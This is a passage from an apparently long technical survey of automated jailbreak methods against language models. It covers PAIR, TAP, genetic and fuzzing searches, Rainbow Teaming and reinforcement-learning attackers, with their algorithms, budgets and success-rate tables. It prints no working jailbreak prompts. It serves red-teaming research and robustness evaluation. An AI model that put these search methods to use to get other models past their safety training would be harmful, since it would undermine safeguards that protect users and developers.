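The reduction in queries applies only to the target model. To make five queries, the program also needs twelve prompts from the attacker model, and twelve topic checks and five scores from the evaluator. These calls cost money too, but the target's provider can't see or limit them unless it also serves the other models. Mehrotra and colleagues put the total at under $3 per request with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

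### TAP against PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker model. TAP used $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and at most ten rounds. Because GPT-4 both scored replies during the search and judged which attacks succeeded in the end, the researchers also labelled the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. The average query counts in brackets include failed requests.

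| Target model | TAP, GPT-4 judge | PAIR, GPT-4 judge | TAP, human labels | PAIR, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% (11.8) | 94% (14.7) | 84% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% (66.4) | 0% (60.0) | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% (23.1) | 56% (37.7) | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 90% (28.8) | 60% (39.6) | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% (22.5) | 44% (47.1) | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% (16.2) | 78% (40.3) | 88% | 62% |
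| Claude 3 Opus | 60% (116.2) | 24% (55.0) | 42% | 22% |

TAP succeeds more often than PAIR on every model by either measure, but its lead on GPT-4 Turbo falls from 40 percentage points to 18 under the human labels. The two methods also seem to have had different query limits. PAIR averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama-2, where it never succeeded, which suggests a cap of 60, while TAP's settings allow up to 400. The larger limit probably explains part of TAP's lead on Claude 3 Opus, where it used twice as many queries as PAIR. On the OpenAI models, TAP succeeded more often with fewer queries on average, so the limit can't fully explain its lead there.

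To see which parts of TAP matter, the researchers removed them one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Without branching, the success rate fell almost to PAIR's, even though the researchers ran this version up to 40 times per request. Removing the topic check more than doubled the number of queries and lowered the success rate, probably because off-topic prompts displaced better ones from the set of ten.

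Ranking prompts by score may matter less than either. In another test, the evaluator answered only yes or no instead of giving a score from 1 to 10. All failed prompts then tied, so the program had to choose among them arbitrarily, yet it succeeded on 86% of the 50 requests, one more request than full TAP. On this evidence, the evaluator helps mainly by removing off-topic prompts and recognising success.

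### How the arrangement fails

The attacker model may refuse, since safety training discourages it from writing jailbreaks. With Vicuna as the target, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests when Mixtral was the attacker, 78% with Vicuna, a smaller model, and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training made GPT-3.5 a worse attacker, but formatting may also have contributed, because they could start an open model's output in the required format but not GPT-3.5's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the refusal problem by fine-tuning 22 open models to comply before using them as attackers.

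An attacker model that does cooperate can easily drift to a milder request, because the target model will answer it. Mehrotra and colleagues found that when the attacker model's history contained an off-topic prompt, its next prompt was more likely to be off-topic too. Discarding these prompts early therefore saves queries and improves later attempts.

A poor evaluator can make the search fail by ending it too soon. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as TAP's evaluator, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The search stopped after an average of 4.4 queries because GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted replies as jailbreaks. Phrase matching did equally badly. Llama Guard reached 26%, but that version had no topic check and used 78.7 queries on average.

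Panfilov and colleagues report that the choice of judge made little difference over many attempts. The two results are compatible because a separate classifier graded every reply from the run, up to 25 per request. A later success could still count even if the judge inside the loop had wrongly accepted an earlier reply. An attacker who stops at the first accepted reply would miss that later success.

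A judge can also be too strict. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human labels on 100 replies. Llama Guard wrongly accepted 7% of failed jailbreaks and missed 47% of successful ones, while GPT-4 wrongly accepted 16% and missed 7%. They chose Llama Guard because they considered false successes worse than missed ones, so PAIR may have kept refining some prompts that had already worked.

### Readable prompts and their limits

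Because the attacker model writes ordinary language, its prompts pass perplexity filters, like other fluent jailbreaks. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that such a filter didn't change the success rate of PAIR or TAP on Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3 cut TAP's success rate from 76% to 33% when it checked the prompts and to 23% when it checked the replies, though neither attack was adapted to Llama Guard.

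Readable prompts often transfer to other models too. Of the PAIR prompts that worked on GPT-4, 65% also worked on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but at most 2% worked on Llama-2 or either Claude model. Of the prompts found on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's, though GCG's did slightly better on GPT-3.5 (57% against 52%). Chao and colleagues think readable prompts transfer because models trained on similar data share weaknesses that a prompt's meaning can exploit.

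A high transfer rate can also indicate a weak attack. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, 18 of the 22 PAIR prompts that worked on GPT-4 Turbo also worked on GPT-4, compared with 24 of TAP's 42. They suggest that PAIR may have succeeded only on the easy requests, which are also easy on other models.

PAIR and TAP need few queries because the attacker model can already generate many plausible rephrasings of a request. For the same reason, they rarely find prompts that the model would be unlikely to write. On Llama-2, GCG found jailbreaks for 54% of the 50 AdvBench requests and TAP for 4%, so TAP missed inputs that would have worked. PAIR also used a narrow range of strategies, and role-play alone could account for 82 of its 88 successes on Vicuna. When Chao and colleagues removed the example prompts from the instructions, the success rate fell from 93% to 76% (the 93% comes from a separate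 run), and the prompts became more direct and less creative.

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models and found that an attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. More capable targets may also have had better safety training, so this doesn't prove that the capability gap caused the drop. Later methods also train the attacker model's weights or let it converse with the target over several turns.

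### PAIR and TAP as baselines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use PAIR and TAP as standard comparisons. Tan, Hsu and colleagues tested both in 2026 on 100 AdvBench requests, with Mixtral as the attacker and HarmBench's classifier as the final judge. They counted only the first ten queries of each run.

| Target model | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 69% |
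| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% |

TAP's success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to 25% with 40 queries. The three closed models are lightweight versions, so the results don't show how either method would do against their developers' strongest models.

The researchers were promoting their own attack, whose judge also scores how specific and complete each reply is. The attack averaged 84.4% on five open models, compared with 72.6% for TAP and 58.8% for PAIR. But it also switches between prepared strategies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of more detailed feedback. The ten-query limit is also harsh for TAP, which can use 20 queries in its first two rounds with its original settings.

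TAP doesn't always outperform PAIR. When Tan, Hsu and colleagues replaced Mixtral with Vicuna-13B as the attacker, PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57% to 37% and TAP's from 76% to 32%. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, measured how harmful the replies were instead of the attack success rate. It also found PAIR much stronger than TAP on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most crime categories, TAP's scores on Gemma-2B were close to those without an attack.

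Papers also run PAIR and TAP with very different search budgets and with different attacker models. *ASTRA* (2025) gave PAIR two streams of five steps, or ten queries instead of 90, and cut TAP's width from ten to two and its depth from ten to five. It used GPT-4o as the attacker model for both. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) allowed PAIR up to twenty queries to test a defence, and *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) used GPT-4 as PAIR's attacker model. A low success rate for PAIR in a new paper may therefore result from a small budget or an attacker model that refuses, and may not show that the target is robust or that a rival attack is better.

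## Genetic algorithms, fuzzing and quality-diversity search

In each round, TAP has an attacker model rewrite its best prompts, scores the results and discards the weakest. Evolutionary search works in much the same way and is far older than language models. The program keeps a population of candidates and repeats four steps:

1. Select some candidates, usually favouring those with high scores.
2. Change them, either by altering one candidate (mutation) or by combining parts of two (crossover).
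3. Send the new candidates to the target and score the results.
4. Decide which old and new candidates stay in the population.

In the toy example, crossover between "kite lamp" and "lamp river" after the first word produces "kite river" and "lamp lamp". "Lamp lamp" has a loss of 3.91, which is worse than both parents. "Kite river" combines the two helpful words, but they may not help together, so the program has to test it.

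None of these steps needs a gradient, and the score can come from output probabilities, a judge or a comparison of two replies. A mutation can replace a sentence or rewrite a whole story, while GCG swaps one token at a time. But the program has no way to predict which changes are promising, so it uses many queries testing bad ones.

### Evolving random tokens

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, evolved universal suffixes from random tokens, using only the text of the target's replies. The population holds 10 to 30 suffixes of 20 to 60 tokens each. To choose a parent, the program draws two suffixes at random and takes the fitter one. It then swaps the ends of two parents and replaces some tokens at random. The best fifth of the population passes unchanged into the next generation.

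Without output probabilities, the program can't compute the token-forcing loss. Instead, an embedding model converts the reply and the desired reply into vectors $u$ and $v$, and the fitness is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

If the desired reply has the vector (1, 0), a reply at (3, 4) scores 0.6 and one at (0, 2) scores 0. Some refusals resemble the desired reply more than others, so the search can make progress before any request succeeds. The program averages each suffix's fitness over 50 randomly chosen requests. Running it for 100 generations takes between 50,000 and 150,000 queries.

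On unseen AdvBench requests, the success rate was 91–98% on Vicuna-7B and 96–100% on Llama-2-7B, depending on the settings. But a reply counted as a success if it began with "Sure, here is a" and contained none of five refusal phrases. The researchers had instructed the models to begin that way if they knew the answer. By this measure, Llama-2 complied with 16.3% of requests without any suffix and Vicuna with 0.6%, although Llama-2 is harder to jailbreak in most other tests. The measure therefore probably reflects obedience to the instruction as well as the harmfulness of the replies. One reply that the paper prints as a success begins with the required words but then turns to advice about crop pests.

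Lapid and colleagues write that their suffixes can transfer between models but give no success rate for transfer. They also concede that a perplexity filter might catch the suffixes because they are gibberish. More recently, *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) also used a genetic search for suffixes with black-box access.

### Evolving a handwritten prompt

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts its genetic search from a readable "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt, a role-play that chatbot users had shared online. A language model rewrites this prompt several times to create the first population. A different, left-to-right method by Zhu and colleagues is also called AutoDAN.

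The fitness $S$ of a prompt is the negative of the token-forcing loss, so the attacker needs the probability of the target string but no gradients. The search works at two levels.

At the word level, the program takes the average fitness of the prompts that contain a word and averages it with the word's score from the previous round. If "gallery" appears in prompts with fitness −2 and −3, and its last score was −3.5, its new score is −3.0. The highest-scoring words then replace their near-synonyms in other prompts.

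At the sentence level, the best prompts pass to the next round unchanged. The program fills the remaining places by choosing prompts with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Since $S$ is a log-probability, $e^{S}$ is the probability of the target string, so a prompt that makes the string twice as likely is twice as likely to be chosen. The algorithm then swaps sentences between the chosen prompts at several points, and a language model rewrites some of the results. The search stops when the target model's reply contains no refusal phrase or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

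The table gives success rates on 520 AdvBench requests. For the GPT columns, a language model checked whether each reply really answered the request.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, phrase matching | Vicuna-7B, GPT | Llama-2-7B, phrase matching | Llama-2-7B, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DAN prompt | 34.2% | 33.9% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| GCG | 97.1% | 87.5% | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| AutoDAN, sentence level only | 97.3% | 95.0% | 56.2% | 58.5% |
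| AutoDAN, both levels | 97.7% | 91.7% | 60.8% | 65.6% |

The word-level search helped on Llama-2, but on Vicuna it lowered the success rate under the stricter judge. The evolved prompts had an average perplexity of about 50, compared with over 1,000 for GCG's, and a perplexity filter did not affect them.

The handwritten starting prompt accounts for a good part of the attack's success. On Llama-2, a simple genetic search that began with a plain instruction to answer everything had a success rate of 27.3%, measured by phrase matching. Starting from the DAN prompt raised this to 41.5%, and having a language model write the mutations, instead of just replacing words with synonyms, raised it to 56.2%.

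The starting prompt also makes the transfer results harder to interpret. Prompts evolved on Llama-2 succeeded on 72.9% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 13.7% for GCG's suffixes, but the original DAN prompt already worked on a third of those requests. The results on GPT-3.5 are better evidence that the search helped, because the original prompt succeeded on 0.4% of requests there and the evolved prompts on 65.8%. Prompts evolved on Vicuna succeeded on only 6.4% of requests to Llama-2.

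A developer can train a model to refuse a well-known role-play and its variants. This may be why the genetic AutoDAN never worked on Llama-3-8B in Turbal and colleagues' tests.

### From software fuzzing to jailbreaks

Software testers have used a similar cycle since 1990. A fuzzer feeds a program random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Popular fuzzers such as American Fuzzy Lop also keep any input that makes the program behave in a new way, because further changes to that input may expose a bug.

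Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, adapted this to jailbreaks. Their program searches for templates, which are texts with a gap where any request can go. It begins with 77 templates that people had written and repeats this cycle:

1. Choose a template from the pool.
2. Have ChatGPT change it by writing a new one in the same style, merging it with another, adding text at the start, shortening it or rephrasing it.
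3. Insert one or more requests, send the prompts to the target and judge the replies.
4. Return the new template to the pool if it worked at least once, and otherwise discard it.

To choose a template, the program arranges the pool as a tree in which each new template hangs below the one it came from. It starts at the root and moves at each level to the template with the highest value of

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

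where $\bar{r}$ is the template's average reward, $n$ is how often the search has visited it, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent and $c$ sets how much the search favours rarely used templates. Suppose $c = 0.5$ and $N = 20$. A template with an average reward of 0.4 and 15 visits scores 0.71, and one with a reward of 0.2 and 4 visits scores 0.75. The search picks the second, although it has done worse so far.

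This rule, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, can still spend too long on the descendants of one early success. GPTFuzzer therefore reduces the reward for long chains of descendants and sometimes stops partway down the tree. In a test on Llama-2-7B, the best template it found worked on 60% of requests, compared with 55% when the program applied the formula without a tree and 37% when it chose templates at random.

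It is harder to tell whether a chatbot has complied with a request than whether a program has crashed, so Yu and colleagues trained a model to judge replies. They labelled 7,700 ChatGPT replies by hand and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 80% of them. On the remaining 1,540, it was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4 and 71.0% for phrase matching. It took 37 seconds to judge them, whereas GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half.

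### How much the starting templates matter

On Llama-2-7B, for 54 of 100 requests, at least one of the 77 handwritten templates worked. GPTFuzzer then attacked the other 46 one at a time, with up to 500 queries each. In a separate run of 50,000 queries in total, it searched for templates that work on many of the 100 requests.

| Starting templates | Hard requests solved (of 46) | Average queries | Best template, 100 requests | Any of the best five |
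|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| Those that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five best | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| Those that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

Before the search, the best handwritten template worked on 20% of the requests and the best five on 47%. Good starting templates greatly reduced the number of queries needed for hard requests. They mattered less with a large query budget, since even templates that had always failed led to ones that worked.

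The judge could have inflated these results. It wrongly accepted 2.7% of the failed jailbreaks in its own test, and at that rate almost any request would produce a false success within 500 queries. But when the search began with templates that had never worked, 25 requests produced no accepted reply, so the judge must have made far fewer such errors on Llama-2's refusals. It may still have accepted some borderline replies.

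Yu and colleagues also ran the search on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together and tested the best five templates on 100 new requests. Over 90% of the requests succeeded with at least one template on Claude 2, as did about 80% on Llama-2-70B and over 60% on GPT-4. The handwritten templates came second to GPTFuzzer's on the commercial models, ahead of GCG, so some of GPTFuzzer's success came from the handwritten templates it started with. The new templates often share expressions and structures with the handwritten ones, and the request stays unchanged, so a filter could look for keywords in the request.

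### Wasting fewer queries

GPTFuzzer tries every new template on every request, so with 200 requests and a budget of 4,000 queries, it can test only 20 templates. *TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dropping a template after it fails on 20 requests in a row (10% of the total). It also adds new mutations, such as one that shows the language model how an earlier template improved and asks it to improve another in the same way. The program learns from past rewards which templates and mutations to choose.

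They compared the two programs on 200 HarmBench requests with the same budget, mutation model and judge, HarmBench's classifier.

| Target model | ASR, GPTFuzzer | ASR, TurboFuzzLLM | Queries per success, GPTFuzzer | Queries per success, TurboFuzzLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 98% | 73.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 100% | 34.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 36% | 100% | 57.1 | 10.2 |
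| Gemma 7B | 100% | 100% | 13.1 | 6.9 |

On GPT-4o, both programs used nearly the whole query budget, so the number of queries per success is about 4,000 divided by the number of successes. It therefore adds no information beyond the success rate. GPTFuzzer's low rates also reflect a budget of 20 queries per request, compared with 500 in its own paper.

Most of TurboFuzzLLM's improvement on GPT-4o depends on its rule for giving up early. Without that rule, its success rate fell from 98% to 31%. It fell to 54% without the new mutations and to 76% without the new selection methods.

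These rates count a request as jailbroken if any template worked on it. On GPT-4o, the program found 38 working templates. When Goel and colleagues tried them on 100 new requests from JailbreakBench, at least one template worked on 97% of them, but the best single template worked on 69%. An older version of GPT-4 was harder to attack. The success rate was 80% after 4,000 queries and reached 100% after about 8,000. The same classifier guided the search and counted the successes, so some of the last few percentage points may be the classifier's mistakes.

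Among more recent fuzzers, *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) targets the chat template, which ordinary users can't edit, and *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) aims to use fewer queries.

### Filling a grid of different attacks

A pool of working templates can consist of many versions of one idea. Quality-diversity search tries to prevent this by looking for the best candidate of each kind. The best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites (2015), keeps an archive of candidates arranged in a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with a particular combination of features, and a new candidate competes only with the one in its own cell.

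Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, by ten attack styles, such as role play or slang. A small version with harmless topics shows how it works. Suppose that the toy model refuses to name colours, animals and fruit, and that a judge scores how fully each reply names one, from 0 to 1. The archive starts like this:

| | Role play | Slang | Misspelling |
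|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.3 | – |
| Animal | 0.2 | – | 0.5 |
| Fruit | – | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The program picks the colour prompt that uses role play, a story about a painter, and has a language model adapt it to animals. The new story, about a zookeeper, scores 0.6 and replaces the prompt that scored 0.2. The program then adapts the zookeeper story to fruit. The result scores only 0.3, but the program keeps it because its cell is empty. Finally, the program turns the painter story into a misspelled request for an animal. This prompt scores 0.4 and is discarded because its cell already holds one that scored 0.5.

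| | Role play | Slang | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.3 | – |
| Animal | **0.6** | – | 0.5 |
| Fruit | **0.3** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The archive now covers seven of nine cells instead of six. If a score of 0.5 counts as success, three of its seven prompts succeed, compared with two of six before. A search that kept only the top-scoring prompts would have discarded the weak fruit story, which may later lead to a better one.

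Rainbow Teaming's judge, a Llama 2 model, compares the replies to the new and old prompts and picks the more harmful one, rather than scoring each reply as in this example. When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced this comparison with Llama Guard's score, success rose according to Llama Guard but fell according to GPT-4, because the search was exploiting the classifier.

The program also chooses the cell before writing the prompt, favouring cells with weak prompts. The original MAP-Elites algorithm instead creates each candidate first and then classifies it. Choosing the cell first removes the need for a classifier, but then nothing checks that a prompt filed under slang actually uses slang.

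GPT-4 judged that, after 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe replies from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 98% from Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Two versions without the exchange between cells did worse, one that wrote each prompt from scratch and one that adapted prompts only within their own cells. A run made 14,000 calls to language models, each with a batch of prompts, and took about two days on the researchers' cluster.

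### Measuring diversity

The number of filled cells measures variety only in the features that the researchers chose. The same story, with small changes, could fill ten cells. To limit this, Rainbow Teaming discards a new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's, which removes about 24% of new prompts. The researchers compared archives with and without this filter. Lower values on the table's similarity measures mean more diverse prompts.

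| Measure | What it compares | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Short word sequences shared with other prompts | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning, according to a language model | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio | How much a file of all the prompts shrinks when compressed | 3.10 | 6.35 |
| Attack success rate | – | 92% | 99% |

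Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells, which raised the success rate but lowered diversity. Choosing an archive by success rate alone would therefore favor the one less useful for finding a model's different weaknesses.

Three of the four similarity measures compare wording directly, so they rate two prompts as diverse if they use the same trick in different words, but not if they use different tricks in similar words. TurboFuzzLLM's count of working templates has the opposite weakness, because near-copies count as separate finds.

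### Training on the archive

A varied set of attacks is also useful as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 15 archives for Llama-2-7B, paired the prompts from 12 of them with refusals, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. The success rate of the 300 prompts in the other three archives, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point.

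However, when the researchers reran the whole search on the fine-tuned model, the success rate reached 39%. The model had become more robust, but much less than the earlier 0.3% rate would imply, because the 300 held-out prompts came from attacks on the old model, while the second search could adapt to the new one. The 39% is the better estimate of how the model would do against an attacker using this method.

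The archive is also limited because it holds only one prompt per cell and people have to choose the categories in advance. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest storing several prompts per cell and finding categories automatically. *RainbowPlus* (2025), which also builds on MAP-Elites, develops the approach further.

### Why the success rates are not comparable

The methods maximise different things, and each paper's success rate is a share of something different.

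| Method | What the search maximises | What the success rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic AutoDAN | The probability of one target string | Requests that the finished prompt jailbreaks |
| GPTFuzzer, TurboFuzzLLM | The number of requests its templates jailbreak | Requests that one, five or all of the templates jailbreak |
| Rainbow Teaming | The harmfulness of the reply in every cell | Prompts in the archive that draw an unsafe reply |

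Rainbow Teaming can fill a cell for fraud with any request about fraud, including one that the model answers easily, whereas AutoDAN has to get an answer to the request it is given. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran Rainbow Teaming on 100 fixed requests from JailbreakBench, writing ten prompts for each and sampling four replies per prompt. It succeeded on only 7 of the requests according to JailbreakBench's classifier, but on 41 according to Llama Guard. PAIR, using the same language model as Rainbow Teaming to write prompts, succeeded on 1 and 11 requests respectively.

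Attacks with equal success rates on the same requests, scored by the same judge, can still differ greatly. Suppose one attack succeeds on 90 of 100 requests with a single template, and another succeeds on 90 with a separate, unrelated prompt for each. The template is more useful to an attacker, who can apply it to new requests without another search, but a developer may be able to block it with one fix. The 90 prompts reveal many more weaknesses to the developer, and blocking one would leave the other 89 working.

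## Attackers that learn: reinforcement learning and strategy libraries

Rainbow Teaming improves its archive over thousands of rounds, but the language model that writes the prompts stays the same. PAIR and TAP start from scratch with every request. To improve with practice, an attacker must store what it learns. It can do this in its weights, which training adjusts to make successful kinds of prompt more probable, or in a written memory, such as a library of strategies, which it consults while its weights stay fixed.

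### The prompt as an action

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and rewarding the actions that turn out well. Here the attacker model is the policy $\pi$, a prompt $x$ is its action, and the judge's score $R$ for the target's reply $y$ is the reward. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

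The KL divergence measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from those of the original language model $\pi_0$. *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that penalizing this divergence keeps the prompts natural. Geisler and colleagues used a similar reward to search for a single suffix, but here the reward is used to train a model that can write prompts for new requests.

Perez and colleagues trained such an attacker in 2022. They first fine-tuned it on questions that had drawn offensive replies from the Gopher chatbot, then switched to reinforcement learning. The reward was $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ was the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. This gives 0.69 at $r = 0.5$ and 4.6 at $r = 0.99$. If the attacker wrote a text without a question mark, the reward was −3.

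With the weakest KL penalty tested, the share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With the strongest penalty, the attacker's questions were about as difficult and as varied as those written by paid human adversaries.

### Too few successes, then too many of the same kind

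At a success rate of 3.7%, a batch of 64 questions has a 91% chance of containing at least one success, so the attacker can learn from almost every batch. A model that refuses well is much harder to learn from. If one prompt in 10,000 succeeds, only about one batch in 157 contains a success. In the others, every prompt scores zero, so the scores don't show which prompts came closest.

Starting from attacks that already work avoids this problem. Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad (2024), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?*, trained a small version of GPT-2 on GCG suffixes from Vicuna, then used reinforcement learning to adapt it to Mistral-7B. The success rate on 400 new requests, measured by phrase matching, rose only from 87% to 91%. Because the original suffix already worked so often, the attacker had plenty of successes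 to learn from but little room to improve.

Once the attacker finds a success, it tends to repeat it. The policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose an attacker on the toy model is initially equally likely to write a story about a painter, which earns an average reward of 0.6, or one about a zookeeper, which earns 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes the painter story 2.7 times as often as the zookeeper story. With $\beta = 0.01$, the ratio rises to about 22,000, although the zookeeper story is nearly as good.

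A larger $\beta$ preserves variety but limits what the attacker can learn. If one prompt in 10,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the best policy with $\beta = 0.2$ succeeds only 1.5% of the time.

### Rewarding variety

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones. If a completely new story earns a bonus of 0.5 and a repeated one earns nothing, the zookeeper story scores 1.0 the first time and the familiar painter story still scores 0.6. The attacker can also learn when every prompt fails, because newer prompts still earn a larger bonus. But as with Rainbow Teaming's diversity measures, an old trick in new words may count as novel.

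*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from OpenAI, separates choosing an attack's goal from finding a way to achieve it. A language model first generates varied goals and a way to score each one. The attacker then makes successive attempts at a goal, and later attempts receive a higher reward if they differ from earlier ones. Because the goals are already varied, the attacker only has to vary its methods.

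### Training the attacker and defender together

A trick that stops working no longer earns a reward. Joint training uses this by training the target to resist while the attacker learns to break it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, applied the idea, which other researchers had tried on a smaller scale, to OpenAI's models. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a task, a defender model and a goal for the attacker.
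2. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack.
3. The program rejects invalid attacks with a reward of zero, then runs the defender on the valid ones.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both models. The attacker's reward depends on reaching its goal, and the defender's on resisting and finishing its own task.

In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Simple attacks appeared before more complex ones. Later attackers were also generally better at breaking earlier defenders, so they could still exploit the old weaknesses.

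When only the attacker learned, it became good at breaking the model it trained against but did worse on others, and it was more likely to settle on one strategy. Training it jointly with a single defender often led it to settle on one strategy too. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks found on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe each model instead of relying on one trick.

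GPT-Red's main results concern prompt injection, so they are weaker evidence about jailbreaks. Its training did include jailbreaks, scored with a rubric for how close the reply came to a maximally harmful answer. To block shortcuts, one filter rejected prompts that already contained the harmful content and only asked for something like a translation of it, and another rejected prompts that didn't resemble a plausible conversation.

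*TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as well as the attacker and defender. The attacker's reward combines the judge's score with a measure of meaning and a penalty for lack of diversity. Training the judge might stop the attacker from exploiting a fixed classifier. But it also changes what counts as success during training, so comparisons need a separate judge.

### Jailbreak-Zero with and without training

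Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, report success rates of 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models. The attacker in these tests, Gemma 3 27B, had no jailbreak training. For each of 200 HarmBench requests, it wrote 1,000 prompts from a simple instruction. Two small open models answered each prompt five times, a classifier scored the answers, and the 30 highest-scoring prompts went to the target. A request counted as jailbroken if any of the 30 worked.

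The attack therefore needs few queries to the target but 10,000 replies from the open models per request. With the same number of calls to the attacker model, it reached 98.0% on GPT-4o and 92.0% on Claude 3.5, compared with 56.5% and 28.0% for PAIR. That comparison excludes the open models' replies. The attacker model mattered much more than its instructions. Vicuna-13B reached only 30.5% on Claude 3.5, while Gemma with PAIR's instructions reached 96.5%.

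Among newer targets, the success rate was 87.5% on GPT-OSS-120B, 56.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and between 14% and 23% on GPT-5 with little reasoning. It was zero on GPT-5 with medium reasoning, but the API rejected most prompts before the model answered, so this result is weak evidence about the model itself.

In the trained version, the attacker gets a category of harm instead of a fixed request and can ask for anything within it. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues generated 20,000 prompts per category and paired prompts that had worked with prompts that had not. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the successful prompt in each pair relative to the failed one. DPO learns from stored examples, so some prompts must have succeeded before training starts.

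They tested the attacker on Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt counted as successful only if Llama Guard classified all five sampled replies as unsafe. "Topics" is the average number of distinct clusters of successful prompts per category. Higher values in the last column mean that the prompts are more like those of real users.

| Attacker | ASR | Topics | Resemblance to real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
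| DPO on successes and failures | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| DPO with near-duplicates removed and natural prompts preferred | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Plain DPO made the attacker more successful but slightly less varied, the same trade-off that Perez and colleagues found. Changing the training examples avoided most of the loss in variety, but success was eight percentage points lower than with plain DPO. Training on nine categories also raised success on categories that the attacker had not trained on, although these gains shrank when there were too many examples per category.

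### Learning during the attack

Red-TTT updates the attacker's weights while it works on a single request. Hu, Li and colleagues have the attacker write 120 prompts in 15 rounds of eight. After each round, the program scores the replies and adjusts a small set of weights added to the attacker. It deletes these added weights before the next request, so nothing carries over.

The reward gives partial credit for replies that are specific or convincing, or that at least engage with the request, so the program gets a useful signal before its first success. The program also includes the best prompts from earlier rounds in each update.

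The update favours the single best prompt, because the attack needs only one success. The program gives prompt $i$ in a set of $n$ the weight

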